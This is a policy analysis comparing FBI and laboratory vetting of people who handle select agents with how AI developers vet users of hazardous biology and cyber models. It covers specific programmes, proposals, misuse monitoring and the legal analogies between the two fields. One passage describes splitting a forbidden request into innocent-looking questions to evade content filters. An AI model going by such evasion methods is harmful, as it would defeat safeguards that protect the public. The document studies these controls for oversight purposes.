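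The investigation shows how misleading suspicious facts can be. Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at the institute, became publicly known as a "person of interest" in 2002. He had had access to the Ames strain, seemed to know how someone might spread anthrax by post, and had filled several prescriptions in 2001 for Cipro, an antibiotic that treats inhaled anthrax. The US Department of Justice later cleared him completely because he had never had access to the rooms that held RMR-1029. It also noted that biodefence researchers often devised attack scenarios for training, and that Cipro was a normal treatment for an infection he had at the time. If investigators had never traced the flask, a panel could have reviewed Hatfill's life in the same way and found many facts that looked suspicious.

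Research on terrorists gives little reason to screen for mental illness. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) cites a review that found mental illness to be no more common among imprisoned terrorists than in the general population. But terrorists typically have a cause and comrades. Ivins, if he was guilty, had neither, so the research may not apply well to a scientist who acts alone for personal reasons.

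### The argument over a national programme

In July 2008 the FBI concluded that Ivins was responsible, and the government began to consider what more it should require of people with access to select agents. One option was a personnel reliability programme, which checks whether people are stable and trustworthy before they get access and keeps checking afterwards. Such programmes began with nuclear and chemical weapons. They may include interviews with referees, medical and psychological examinations, random drug tests, credit checks and polygraphs, and they usually require staff to report on themselves and each other.

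The main argument for extending this to every select agent laboratory was that the government should identify dangerous people before they act. A records check mostly finds people who have already been in trouble, and Ivins seems to have had no disqualifying record. The idea was also practical, at least in government laboratories, because the Army, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health all had some kind of programme for biological work. The panel's findings later strengthened the argument, because an investigator who interviewed the first psychiatrist would have learned things that were in no database.

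The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on the misuse of biological research, called a national programme "unnecessary at this time" in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (May 2009). The board thought the laws passed since 2001 had already dealt with much of the problem. It had also learned that the FBI now compared approved people's names with certain databases about every six months, so it worried less that someone could become a restricted person and go unnoticed for years.

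The board found very little evidence that the additional tests could identify people who would misuse pathogens. It also expected the tests to do harm, because talented young scientists could choose a field with less intrusive rules and research might move abroad. Those who stayed might become isolated from other scientists, which the board thought could increase the danger from insiders.

It also argued that rules designed around nuclear material are a poor fit for pathogens. Most select agents occur in nature, and a tiny sample can grow into a large quantity, so guarding laboratory stocks removes only part of the risk. This is true of anthrax in general, but less so of Ames, the strain in the letters. Ames came from a single outbreak in Texas in 1981, and nobody has recorded it in nature since.

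Some of the board's reasoning is weak. It took the low refusal rate as a sign that institutions already screen their staff extremely well, but the National Research Council pointed out that the same figures could mean the check is too lax. The board also acknowledged in a footnote that it had received no briefing on what the anthrax investigation revealed about personnel reliability, although that case had prompted the remedy it was rejecting. A briefing would have shown that information about Ivins existed, but not that a national programme would have interpreted it correctly.

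Instead of a national programme, the board wanted the FBI to close gaps in its check, and it wanted laboratories and professional societies to encourage a stronger sense of responsibility among scientists. It also asked the government to shorten the list of select agents or divide it by risk.

The National Research Council committee that reported the same year examined several additions to the check. One was a credit check, since money had often motivated spies, but the committee found no level of debt that should disqualify a graduate student with loans. Money had also become a rarer motive, as it was the sole motive for 74 per cent of the known American spies who began in the 1980s but for only one of those who began after 1990. The committee thought drug tests might be worth considering for the most dangerous agents, but had too little information to say that they would reduce the risk.

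The committee also recommended making the system more lenient by letting appeals consider circumstances, such as how long ago an offence took place. By then 58 people had appealed against a refusal and 22 had won, but an appeal could only correct factual errors. The regulations still do not allow appeals by restricted persons to consider such circumstances.

### Tier 1

President Obama settled the dispute with a compromise in Executive Order 13546, issued in July 2010. The order, which CustomsMobile reproduces, required the Departments of Health and Agriculture to choose the Tier 1 agents partly by their potential to cause mass casualties or devastating economic damage. The departments had 15 months to propose special security standards for these agents and 27 months to issue final rules.

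The order set up a panel of officials from the Departments of Defense, Justice and Energy and other agencies, and gave it four months to recommend which agents belonged in Tier 1 and how laboratories should ensure that staff who handle them are reliable. The order also required agencies to review any of their own security rules that went further than the new ones, and to revise or drop them where appropriate, because the government worried that inconsistent rules could discourage research.

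The rules that followed in 2012 require an institution to assess a person's suitability before giving them access to a Tier 1 agent, and to keep assessing it for as long as the access lasts. Supporters of a reliability programme got a continuing judgement of character for the agents they feared most, while opponents avoided a national standard and any such requirement for the other listed agents.

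At the end of 2024, Tier 1 had 14 agents and toxins, including those that cause anthrax, plague, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, the share of entities registered for at least one of them has averaged around half since 2015. In 2024 there were 119 such entities, including all eight with laboratories at the highest level of containment. If these 119 had the average number of approved staff, they would employ about 4,600 approved people. Not all of them would handle Tier 1 agents, and the programme's published totals do not show how many do.

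### How an institution judges its own staff

The regulations define what a suitability assessment must achieve but leave most of the method to the institution. The institution's security plan must describe how it assesses people before they have access, how the responsible official shares relevant information with safety and security staff, and how it monitors people once they have access. The institution must also give staff a way to report incidents or conditions, in themselves or in colleagues, that could make someone unsafe around the agents, and train them to use it. The regulations do not specify which records to read or which facts disqualify someone, so a university might confirm an applicant's degrees and telephone former supervisors, while a military laboratory might add a medical review and random drug tests.

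The scientist in the earlier example has a clean record, but he hates his employer and imagines causing an accident. If he applies to work with anthrax, a call to his last supervisor might reveal a history of threats. If it doesn't and he starts work, a colleague may hear him talk about the accident and tell the responsible official. The official could ask him about it, consult the security staff, and suspend his access while they decide what to do.

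If the laboratory ends his access, the responsible official must immediately tell the CDC or APHIS and give the reason. The Federal Select Agent Program advises taking back his keys, changing locks, and disabling his passwords and key cards. The duty to notify applies only when access has ended, so a laboratory that suspends someone for a month, or decides not to request access for him in the first place, apparently need not tell the government. Another laboratory might then hire him without hearing about it.

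Local judgement has an advantage over a records search because colleagues see how a person behaves, but it also leaves the decision to people with reasons to avoid it. A department head may depend on the scientist's grants, and a postdoctoral researcher may depend on his reference. Friends may not want to end his career over what could be a bad month. The requirement to self-report is weaker still. Ivins omitted his psychiatric history from his medical forms year after year, and scientists who think they will lose their work if they answer honestly may avoid treatment as well as disclosure.

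### Whether suitability assessments find dangerous people

No published study appears to have measured this. The best evidence concerns tests an institution might choose to use, and most of it predates the 2012 rules.

Integrity tests, which ask job applicants about their honesty and their attitudes to theft, predict ordinary misconduct at work, but the National Research Council found no research linking their results to behaviour that matters for national security. Someone who would help steal a laptop might refuse to help steal plague bacteria. Clinical personality tests can detect some mental disorders, and many employers use them for police officers and nuclear plant staff, but there is little evidence that bioterrorists tend to have any particular disorder.

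The polygraph has been studied more, and the results are discouraging for screening. The committee took an example from an earlier study, in which 10 of 10,000 employees are spies and the test is fairly accurate by the standards of the field. A threshold that caught eight of the spies would also fail 1,598 loyal employees, while one that failed only about 40 loyal employees would miss eight of the spies. An institution with 39 approved staff would seldom encounter a real threat, so it could never learn from experience whether its own method was any better.

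Peer reporting is harder to test, but it may be the most promising part of the rules. Many of the people the NSABB consulted thought a culture of responsibility was the best defence against insiders, though this is an opinion, not a measurement. At Fort Detrick, colleagues saw Ivins deteriorate and stayed silent. Training may have made such silence less common since 2012. The government could partly find out, because laboratories tell it why they end each person's access. Publishing how many of those decisions began with a colleague's report would show whether people use the system, but not how many of the people reported were dangerous.

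Laboratories can also reduce the danger without judging anyone's character. Under a two-person rule, nobody works with a dangerous agent alone. If the government's account of the letters is correct, such a rule would have made it much harder for Ivins to spend nights alone in the laboratory. It would also make research slower and more expensive. Imperiale's *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability* reports a general lack of support for the rule at the board's public consultation in April 2009.

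## AI access programmes and proposals: how users of hazardous models are vetted

A biologist who wants a version of a hazardous model that refuses fewer requests needs approval from the company that made it. The company sets the criteria, does the checks and can end the access. So far, companies have mostly vetted employers and relied on them to vet their own researchers.

### OpenAI's programmes for biologists

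OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a short help page, describes what is probably the company's oldest such programme, since it cites the system card for ChatGPT agent. Only select institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI qualify, and they request an application from their account representative. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls and its intended use of the model. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, which could help to protect people or to harm them. OpenAI still blocks answers associated with "weaponization or other acute risks" and monitors for abuse. It does not list the subjects that become available or specify a minimum standard of biosafety.

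OpenAI's newer programme, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, covers the company's mainline models and also accepts organisations without a signed agreement. Applicants must prove their identity and show that they belong to the organisation, that they are authorised to apply on its behalf, and that the research fits its mission. Approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which presumably means investors examining a biotechnology company.

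Under the contract, OpenAI delegates much of the vetting to its customers. Customers confirm that they have ways to report misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, and "background checks where appropriate". They also name someone to monitor insider threats and oversee use of the programme, a role similar to that of the responsible official in a select agent laboratory. If a customer suspects misuse, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI may suspend or end access "in its sole discretion", without a refund, and the terms provide no appeal.

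OpenAI keeps its most capable biology models for a third programme, GPT-Rosalind. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* lists Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first customers. These are large companies with compliance departments. In September 2026 the programme left preview and opened to eligible organisations worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*.

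Vetting matters most in this programme because OpenAI has removed some of the other protection. It trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and it did not deploy the automatic monitors that can block an unsafe answer in real time. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, but OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes trusted access as the "primary safeguard". If OpenAI approves the wrong customer and the request looks innocent, it may discover the mistake only after the model has answered.

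Before approving a company or university, OpenAI examines the organisation's mission, proposed use, governance and ability to control access. It also runs business verification and "compliance-screening checks". OpenAI does not specify what these checks include, but in other industries they usually include a comparison with sanctions lists.

Government bodies have a separate route to access. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme that offers access to selected American and allied agencies with public health or biodefence missions, and sponsors outside developers who build defences. Early recipients included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

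### A postdoctoral researcher applies

Suppose a postdoctoral researcher at an American university wants to use GPT-Rosalind for work on an Ebola vaccine. If her university has an Enterprise agreement with OpenAI, she asks its administrator or account team for access. If not, the head of her laboratory can apply through an academic plan, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Approval for another laboratory at the university does not cover hers.

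When an organisation applies directly, someone with authority to represent it must submit the application. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, that person also had to pass a government ID check during the preview. The organisation describes its research, and OpenAI decides whether it qualifies for the Discovery or Research tier. Discovery is for everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments. It uses the older 5.5 model with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. Research is for "frontier biological work" and adds GPT-6 Rosalind Research, presumably the model OpenAI released in October as GPT-Rosalind-6. Moving from Discovery to Research requires another review.

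If OpenAI approves the organisation, its own administrators add the individual users. The system card requires them to admit only people with a legitimate need and to remove those who no longer have one. An administrator or the laboratory head therefore probably decides whether the postdoctoral researcher may use the model. Nobody has to search criminal, immigration or terrorism records for her name, which the FBI would do if she wanted to handle the virus.

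Once a user has access, OpenAI looks for signs of misuse with automated classifiers, account-level signals, information from the customer and, where available, specialist reviewers. How closely it can monitor use depends on how the customer has set up the model. OpenAI compares activity with the approved purpose, so a vaccine researcher who started asking about an unrelated toxin might prompt a review. Monitoring can also catch people who misrepresented themselves. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the researchers had hidden their location and the purpose of their work.

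### Anthropic's cyber programme and Google DeepMind's protein model

Anthropic has been slower to open its top models to biologists. It gave Claude Fable 5 a deliberately broad biology filter to avoid delaying the model while it refined the filter, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It later narrowed the filter, but Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Opus 5, which left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional drug development, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. Anthropic said it would close this gap through trusted access for vetted researchers.

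Anthropic's vetting procedure for computer security is better documented. A security engineer may need to find the same weaknesses as a criminal, so filters against hacking obstruct both. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes the Cyber Verification Program, a free scheme for security professionals. Applicants give details of themselves and their organisation, describe their security work and attest to certain security controls. Anthropic then places them in the highest tier that the information supports.

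An organisation applies to Anthropic once, and its administrators assign places to staff. Anthropic also lets independent researchers apply, which neither the FBI's check nor OpenAI's biology programmes allow, but gives them only "Defense" access. The other tier, "Red Team", presumably permits more work that imitates an attack. Participants generally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. Anthropic exempts internal use by organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models.

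Google DeepMind offers two kinds of access to AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures. Anyone may use a version that runs on the company's computers, but only people who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) cites this as a commercial example of tiered access. The affiliation check may protect Google DeepMind's business as much as the public, because a pharmaceutical company is no more likely than a university to build a weapon but could pay for the model.

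### No published refusal rate

There appear to be no published counts of applicants, approvals or refusals for any of these programmes. OpenAI's help pages and application forms do not give waiting times. Anthropic aims to reply to cyber applicants within seven business days, but the reply may be a request for more information, and actual waiting times may differ from the target.

The government has published both kinds of figure for the FBI's check, though the latest processing time dates from 2009. Similar figures from developers would show how long legitimate scientists wait, and whether small companies or universities in poorer countries fail vetting more often than Moderna does. They would not establish that the vetting stops dangerous people.

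If an organisation wants to question OpenAI's decision to reject it for GPT-Rosalind access, OpenAI tells it only to follow the instructions in its notice or contact support.

### NTI's four risk levels

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The framework covers biological AI tools rather than general chatbots. These tools are models trained on biological data such as genomes or protein structures. Carter and Butchello interviewed developers and funders about six cases of managed access, consulted 15 more people and held a workshop in September 2025. The framework is therefore based on expert opinion, and nobody has yet tested whether its checks keep out people who intend harm.

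Carter and Butchello base the conditions for access on both a tool's risk and the form in which a user gets it, such as the full model or an application programming interface (API). The full model includes its code, training data and weights, while an API lets people send requests to a model on someone else's computers.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
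|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general protein or genome model without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
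| 4, high | Trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with new experiments on variants | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

For tools above the lowest level, users who get access through an API face a check one step less strict than those who receive the full model, because the host can monitor use and keep the safeguards in place. For tools at levels 3 and 4, the licence for the full model should forbid further sharing.

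The checks are cumulative. Carter and Butchello offer them as guidance that developers can adapt:

- **An identifiable, legitimate user** passes an automated check of an email address or phone number. The developer also confirms an affiliation with an institution or group that has a legitimate interest in such tools. It can rely on an institutional email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation and, if the institution is unfamiliar, its website or other public information.
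- **A user with a reason** also proves their identity more firmly, by a phone or video call or with government identification. The developer checks that they belong to the scientific community, through publications, an ORCID number (a researcher's permanent identifier), conferences, or the mission of their company. A reasonable explanation may again be enough. The user completes training on preventing misuse, if a course exists.
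- **A user with a specific project** also provides documents about it. The developer may check the grant, look for institutional support or oversight, or contact someone else at the institution who knows the plans.

The requirements come mostly from customer screening by companies that make DNA to order. For sequences that resemble a pathogen's, these companies often ask for signed approval from an institution's biosafety officer, which is stricter than anything NTI suggests at level 4. Carter and Butchello accept lighter checks because a software tool supplies a design but no physical material.

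They worry more about excluding people. Checks of legitimacy tend to favour established, wealthy institutions over new ones and those in poorer countries, so the framework repeatedly allows for "a reasonable explanation". This allowance helps an honest scientist at an obscure institute, but an explanation is also the easiest requirement for a dishonest applicant to fake. One person they interviewed wanted a human rather than an automated system to judge such cases. Human review would cost money, and many academic developers have neither the staff nor the funding to examine project plans for years after they publish a model.

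A legitimate scientist with a grant and a secret grudge would pass even the strictest checks. Bruce Ivins, if he was guilty of the 2001 anthrax attacks, had the employer, publications and research project needed to pass them.

### Vouching by institutions

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that hosts of biological AI tools screen their users as banks screen customers. Banks must establish who their customers are, refuse those under sanctions, and watch for suspicious transactions. The paper recommends this approach because checking the content alone does not work well. Software can compare a new protein with known pathogens, but it may miss a dangerous design that resembles none of them, and nobody can reliably predict from a sequence whether the protein will cause disease.

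A scientist would apply through her institution, which would confirm her identity, her role and the purpose of her work. The model's host would decide which institutions to trust. It might look for a biosafety committee, federally funded research under established oversight or a good compliance record, and require more for a model that designs whole genomes than for a small protein model. Independent researchers would need an institution to sponsor them. Feldman and colleagues regard a refusal to sponsor someone as a further signal of risk, but a university might refuse simply to avoid the paperwork or liability.

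The institution also checks that the applicant is not on any government exclusion list, such as the Treasury's sanctions list, the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations or the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to particular foreign parties. A conviction under biological weapons laws also disqualifies an applicant. These criteria are much narrower than the FBI's. They would let a biologist convicted of tax evasion use the model, though the FBI's would bar her from handling anthrax.

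After access begins, the host screens what the model produces. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a vaccine researcher who generates sequences resembling influenza proteins. The system flags them, a reviewer sees that they fit the researcher's declared purpose, and the researcher continues working. The same sequences from someone who claimed to be studying mitochondrial genomes would lead to a closer review. The host also looks at behaviour over months, since requests that are acceptable individually may be worrying when taken together. Only a person, not software, could suspend or revoke access.

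An institution that repeatedly vouches for bad users could lose access for all its staff. This gives it a reason to vet carefully, but also to keep quiet about problems it discovers. Feldman and colleagues also want hosts to share a register of people who have lost access, so that those people cannot simply move to another provider. This goes further than the select agent rules, under which a laboratory apparently need not report a temporary suspension. But they leave appeals to each host. Without a common procedure, one company's mistake could exclude a scientist from every major tool, and she might have to appeal to each company separately.

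An existing host could adopt the proposal through its terms of service, without any new law. The proposal does not address models whose weights anyone can download. Feldman and colleagues concede that a state could set up a front institution, and that no access system fully protects against an insider who works slowly and carefully.

### Credentials for particular kinds of content

In the schemes described so far, the developer mostly decides whether someone gets the tool. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) instead proposes letting everyone use the same model and requiring credentials only when an answer falls into a sensitive category. In its example for pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to all, laboratory protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

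The main argument for vetting users is that a filter cannot judge requests like the vaccine designer's from the words alone. Attackers can also split a forbidden question into several innocent ones and combine the answers. If those questions require a credential too, the attacker needs a real credential as well as clever wording.

Wybitul distinguishes two uses of this system. If a developer asks for verification only where the model would otherwise refuse, honest users lose nothing, because they can still accept the refusal. He argues that this need not reduce safety if the checks deter nearly all adversaries. An identity check alone may not do so, since an insider can prove who he is. If the developer also restricts answers that are now freely available, it makes some attacks harder but inconveniences legitimate users.

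He estimates that this inconvenience would be small in biology. Even if every pathogen-related question required verification, the requirement would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. An identity check would cost less than $2 per user. But the burden would be uneven, because a virologist might face the requirement in nearly every conversation.

The certificate is harder to arrange. Wybitul suggests using governments' existing certifications for work with dangerous pathogens but does not name one. In the United States, the nearest equivalent is probably approval to handle select agents, but many computational biologists and vaccine designers never handle these agents and could not get that approval. He recognises that some countries have no suitable certificate and suggests manual approval for scientists there. He also warns that a system linking real names to questions could be used for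 surveillance.

SecureBio's three tiers of test prompts offer a starting point for drawing the boundaries between categories. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) also tags the prompts that concern select agents. A developer could use the tag to require FBI approval for those questions alone, although a scientist may need to understand a pathogen without ever possessing it. Marshall and colleagues found little guidance on how to give verified researchers access.

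### Restricting the training data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling data before a model is trained on them. Models get much of their capability from training data, so the controls would apply to new data that could enable a model to design more dangerous pathogens. They would not apply to existing data.

Their evidence comes from models trained with and without viral data. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data for ESM3, a protein design model, made it worse at tasks involving viruses. Excluding the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms had a similar effect on Evo 2, a genome model. When some of the same researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. These results support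 controls on data, but they also show that someone with the data and an open model can quickly undo a developer's precautions.

Bloomfield and colleagues divide biological data into five levels. The vast majority is at level 0 and stays unrestricted. Level 1 covers general sequence and structure data on viruses that infect complex organisms, and requires managed access. Level 2 adds data on properties such as the ability of animal viruses to cross between species, and requires accreditation of the user's identity. At level 3, which covers the transmissibility and virulence of viruses that infect humans, someone must also approve the intended use. Level 4 covers data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than known natural variants, and requires "pre-screening". The proposal does not define this term, which could mean anything from a longer form to an FBI check.

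Researchers would work with data at the two highest levels inside a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff or software would check the results before they leave. OpenSAFELY does this with health records in England. For the most hazardous data, researchers could train a model but could not take its raw weights away. Such environments are still unproven for very large AI training runs, which would need far more computing power.

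The weakest assumption in Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal is that dangerous abilities depend on the data at the higher levels. Several models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will spread or survive, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if models can generalise that well.

The proposal for an independent Pathogen Data Board is more specific than the others about the rights of the people being checked. Committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and scientists have complained that the decisions seem arbitrary and are hard to contest. To avoid these problems, the board would write clear rules, and researchers would get decisions within a guaranteed time and could appeal to a neutral body. The rules would apply to private companies as well as to scientists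 with government grants, as the select agent rules do.

### The programmes and proposals compared

"Not stated" in the table means that the published terms or proposal set out no such check or procedure.

| Programme or proposal | Who vets | What they check | Criminal or security record | Appeal | Monitoring afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI special access | OpenAI | Institution, its biosafety and security, purpose | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI watches for abuse |
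| OpenAI trusted access for biology | OpenAI vets the organisation, which vets its users | Identity, affiliation, purpose | Customer's own background checks "where appropriate" | Not stated | Customer oversees use and reports problems within 24 hours |
| GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI vets the organisation, which vets its users | Identity of the applicant, affiliation, purpose, governance | Compliance screening, contents not stated | Query through notice or support | Classifiers, account signals, some specialist review |
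| Anthropic cyber programme | Anthropic; administrators assign places | Identity, organisation if any, purpose, security controls | Not among the listed application materials | Unclear | Anthropic generally retains data to detect misuse |
| Carter and Butchello, strictest checks | Developer or hosting platform | Identity, affiliation, scientific standing, project | Not stated | Not stated | Oversight of API use; licence terms for full copies |
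| Feldman and colleagues | Institution vouches; host decides which institutions to trust | Identity, affiliation, purpose | Government exclusion lists and biological weapons convictions | Left to each host | Outputs and long-term behaviour |
| Wybitul | Developer, using identity services and existing certificates | Identity or biosafety certificate, depending on content | Only if a certificate requires it | Not stated | Logs and audits |
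| Bloomfield and colleagues | Data providers and committees under a national board's rules | Identity, institution, purpose | Not stated; top level has undefined "pre-screening" | Independent body | Access logs, unusual activity, checks on results |

Nearly all AI access programmes and proposals include checks on identity, affiliation and purpose, which work best against an outsider pretending to be a scientist. Criminal and security records get much less attention, although they are almost all that the FBI examines.

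### Reasons for leaving out a government check

Of the four, only Feldman and colleagues present the select agent programme as a model. They admire its division of labour, in which the government sets the rules and institutions control access from day to day. The CDC or APHIS grants or denies each person's access, and a university cannot overrule a refusal, but Feldman and colleagues describe these decisions as taking place within the institution, with the FBI's assessment only informing them. The programme is therefore more centralised than the one they propose.

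None of the four argues against government background checks in principle. Feldman and colleagues rely on institutions because institutions already know their researchers and because checking every individual would require sustained government funding, staff and infrastructure. They would accept federal vetting for the riskiest models, perhaps by the Department of Energy or the CDC, and call it the most rigorous option and the hardest to set up.

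Carter and Butchello raise other concerns that would count against an FBI-style check, although they do not mention them in connection with one. Foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by the American government. One interviewee thought some scientists would hesitate to identify themselves at all, fearing that their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

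Bloomfield and colleagues think the greater danger is leaving too much to institutions. They think university committees and the agencies that fund the research may be too close to the scientists to judge the risks objectively. Feldman and colleagues value that closeness because the people who work with a scientist know the most about her. Ivins's colleagues noticed his decline but did not report it, which gives some support to both sides.

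A developer can check a passport, buy a commercial background report and compare a name with public sanctions lists, but it cannot itself search the FBI's records, classified terrorism databases or the government's immigration files. Laboratory directors could not search these records either, so in 2002 Congress required the government to do it.

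## Reasoning by analogy: which lessons carry over from pathogens to models

Congress could help AI developers as it helped laboratories in 2002, by having the FBI check everyone who wants access to a hazardous model with relaxed safeguards. Whether this makes sense depends on how similar these people are to scientists who want to work with pathogens such as anthrax.

### A comparison from 2023

*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is the fullest comparison so far between the select agent programme and AI regulation. Anderson-Samways and Acharya read the literature on the programme and interviewed three former CDC inspectors, one of whom had since taken a senior post at a laboratory that the programme inspects. They warn that some of their lessons are general ideas about regulation that the programme only illustrates.

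Anderson-Samways and Acharya mainly propose licensing companies that develop the riskiest models. Most licences concern the sale or use of a finished product, but the select agent rules also cover research. They think AI licensing should too, because someone could steal a dangerous model before its release. As evidence that licensing works, they report that the select agent programme suspended or revoked 10 registrations from 2003 to 2016, when it had about 300 registered entities. From 2014 to 2021, the CDC also received 113 requests for experiments that might need special approval. Twenty needed it, and the CDC refused eight.

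The regulator does sometimes refuse laboratories, but it is harder to tell whether this made anyone safer, because nobody knows what the 10 laboratories would otherwise have done. All three interviewees thought registration was effective, but they are former officials and are unlikely to call their own programme ineffective.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya are more critical of the list of agents. A list is clear and makes inspections easier, but this one covers organisms already known to be dangerous, and someone could engineer an unlisted organism into something worse. They prefer Canada's system, which requires a licence for work with human pathogens generally and makes research laboratories plan for the risks of their own projects. Canada also lists its most sensitive agents, which account for only 0.2 per cent of the laboratory work it regulates.

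The paper gives the FBI's check on individuals only a few lines. It calls the process "basically a thorough background check", although the FBI interviews nobody. It also repeats a claim that government agencies and accredited public universities are exempt. That exemption can hardly extend to their staff, since the FBI refused in 2003 to exempt 400 Defense Department employees. The brevity makes sense because the paper compares laboratories to companies that train models, and laboratory scientists to those companies' employees. A customer who uses the finished model is more like a laboratory that receives a shipment, and the paper does not discuss which customers should qualify.

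*Catching bugs* seems to have received no direct reply. *An FDA for AI?*, by Carpenter and Ezell, examines a different precedent, the approval of new medicines, and finds several reasons to think that a simple version of it would suit advanced AI badly. Like *Catching bugs*, it is about approving models, so the comparison between pathogen researchers and model users has to start almost from scratch.

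### Legal power

The FBI's check depends on two powers that an AI company lacks. The FBI can search government files, and people who evade the check can go to prison. Someone who lies to an AI company breaks a contract and loses an account, which is a weak deterrent for someone who needs the account only once. A few such lies might amount to fraud, but it does not appear to be a federal crime for a person in a forbidden category to have access to a hazardous model.

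Congress could grant both powers, but a law on models would face objections that a law on anthrax does not, because a model provides information. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines how developers might challenge a scheme for licensing models or classifying AI research under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. It concludes that effective regulation is possible if legislators draft it carefully. A rule on who may ask a model certain questions seems at least as open to a free speech challenge as a rule on releasing the model. The rule on questions would probably be easier to defend if everyone could still use the ordinary version of the model.

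### What the user receives

Accessing a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers, differs from possessing a pathogen in ways that mostly favour the developer. Copied weights are more like a pathogen.

| | Select agent | Hosted model | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user make more? | Yes, by growing it, unless it is a toxin | No | Yes, by copying the file |
| Who can see the user's work? | Colleagues and inspectors, some of the time | The developer, through its logs | Nobody outside |
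| Can the supplier end access? | The laboratory can, unless the user has hidden a sample | Yes, at once | No |
| What else does the user need? | A laboratory | An internet connection | Suitable computers |

A developer that approves the wrong person for a hosted model can revoke access, although it cannot take back answers the person has already read. It can therefore accept a lighter initial check than a laboratory should. Once a developer has given someone a model's weights, it cannot take them back, whereas a laboratory still has locks, colleagues and inspections after a scientist gains access. The check before someone receives weights should therefore be stricter than the check for access to anthrax.

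Screening users is useless where the same capability is already public. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The survey examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5 per cent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Screening pathogen researchers has a similar problem, since most select agents also occur in nature, but an open model is much easier to obtain than a virulent strain from the wild. The benefit of screening model users depends on how much better the restricted model is than anything a refused applicant can download.

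### What the law would list

Even a law based on a list of organisms causes disputes, because species boundaries are unclear in microbiology. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite 13 documented cases by 2016 in which doubt about whether a microbe was on the list led to collections being destroyed.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya also describe an attempt to regulate pathogens by their dangerous properties instead of by name. In 2010 a National Research Council committee considered whether regulators could predict from a genome how harmful an organism would be. It concluded that such predictions would not be reliable enough for regulation for decades. Anderson-Samways and Acharya expect the same difficulty in predicting what a model will be able to do. However, a regulator deciding who may use a finished model does not have to predict much, because testers can question the model, whereas they cannot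 ethically test a new virus on people.

Even with testing, someone must choose a threshold, and developers have set and reworded their own. A fixed threshold would also cover more models every year. OpenAI's High rating in biology already applies to cheap models that people use for ordinary office work. The government can check everyone who handles a select agent because most biologists never do. A law that required checks on users of every model above a fixed capability could eventually cover most people who use AI. It would be better to require checks for a specific form of access, such as use with the biological safeguards off, and not for the ordinary version.

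### Who would apply

The FBI tracks about 8,900 approved people, all in one country, whereas a model's potential users live all over the world. Enough of them could apply to have kept the FBI's 2003 staff busy for more than a year. A foreign applicant could also pass because the FBI searches no foreign criminal records except Canadian ones.

Pathogen researchers have to work in person, so their colleagues see them most days, and the suitability assessments for the most dangerous agents depend on this contact. A model's user may work alone at home, so an employer who vouches for him may know little about what he does in the evening. But a developer can read every question the user asks the model, while a laboratory director learns only some of what researchers do in the lab.

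### How much a model helps

Anthrax is dangerous whoever holds it, whereas the danger from a model depends on how much it adds to what its user could already do. The results of the best experiment on this were fairly reassuring, but the models it tested are now out of date.

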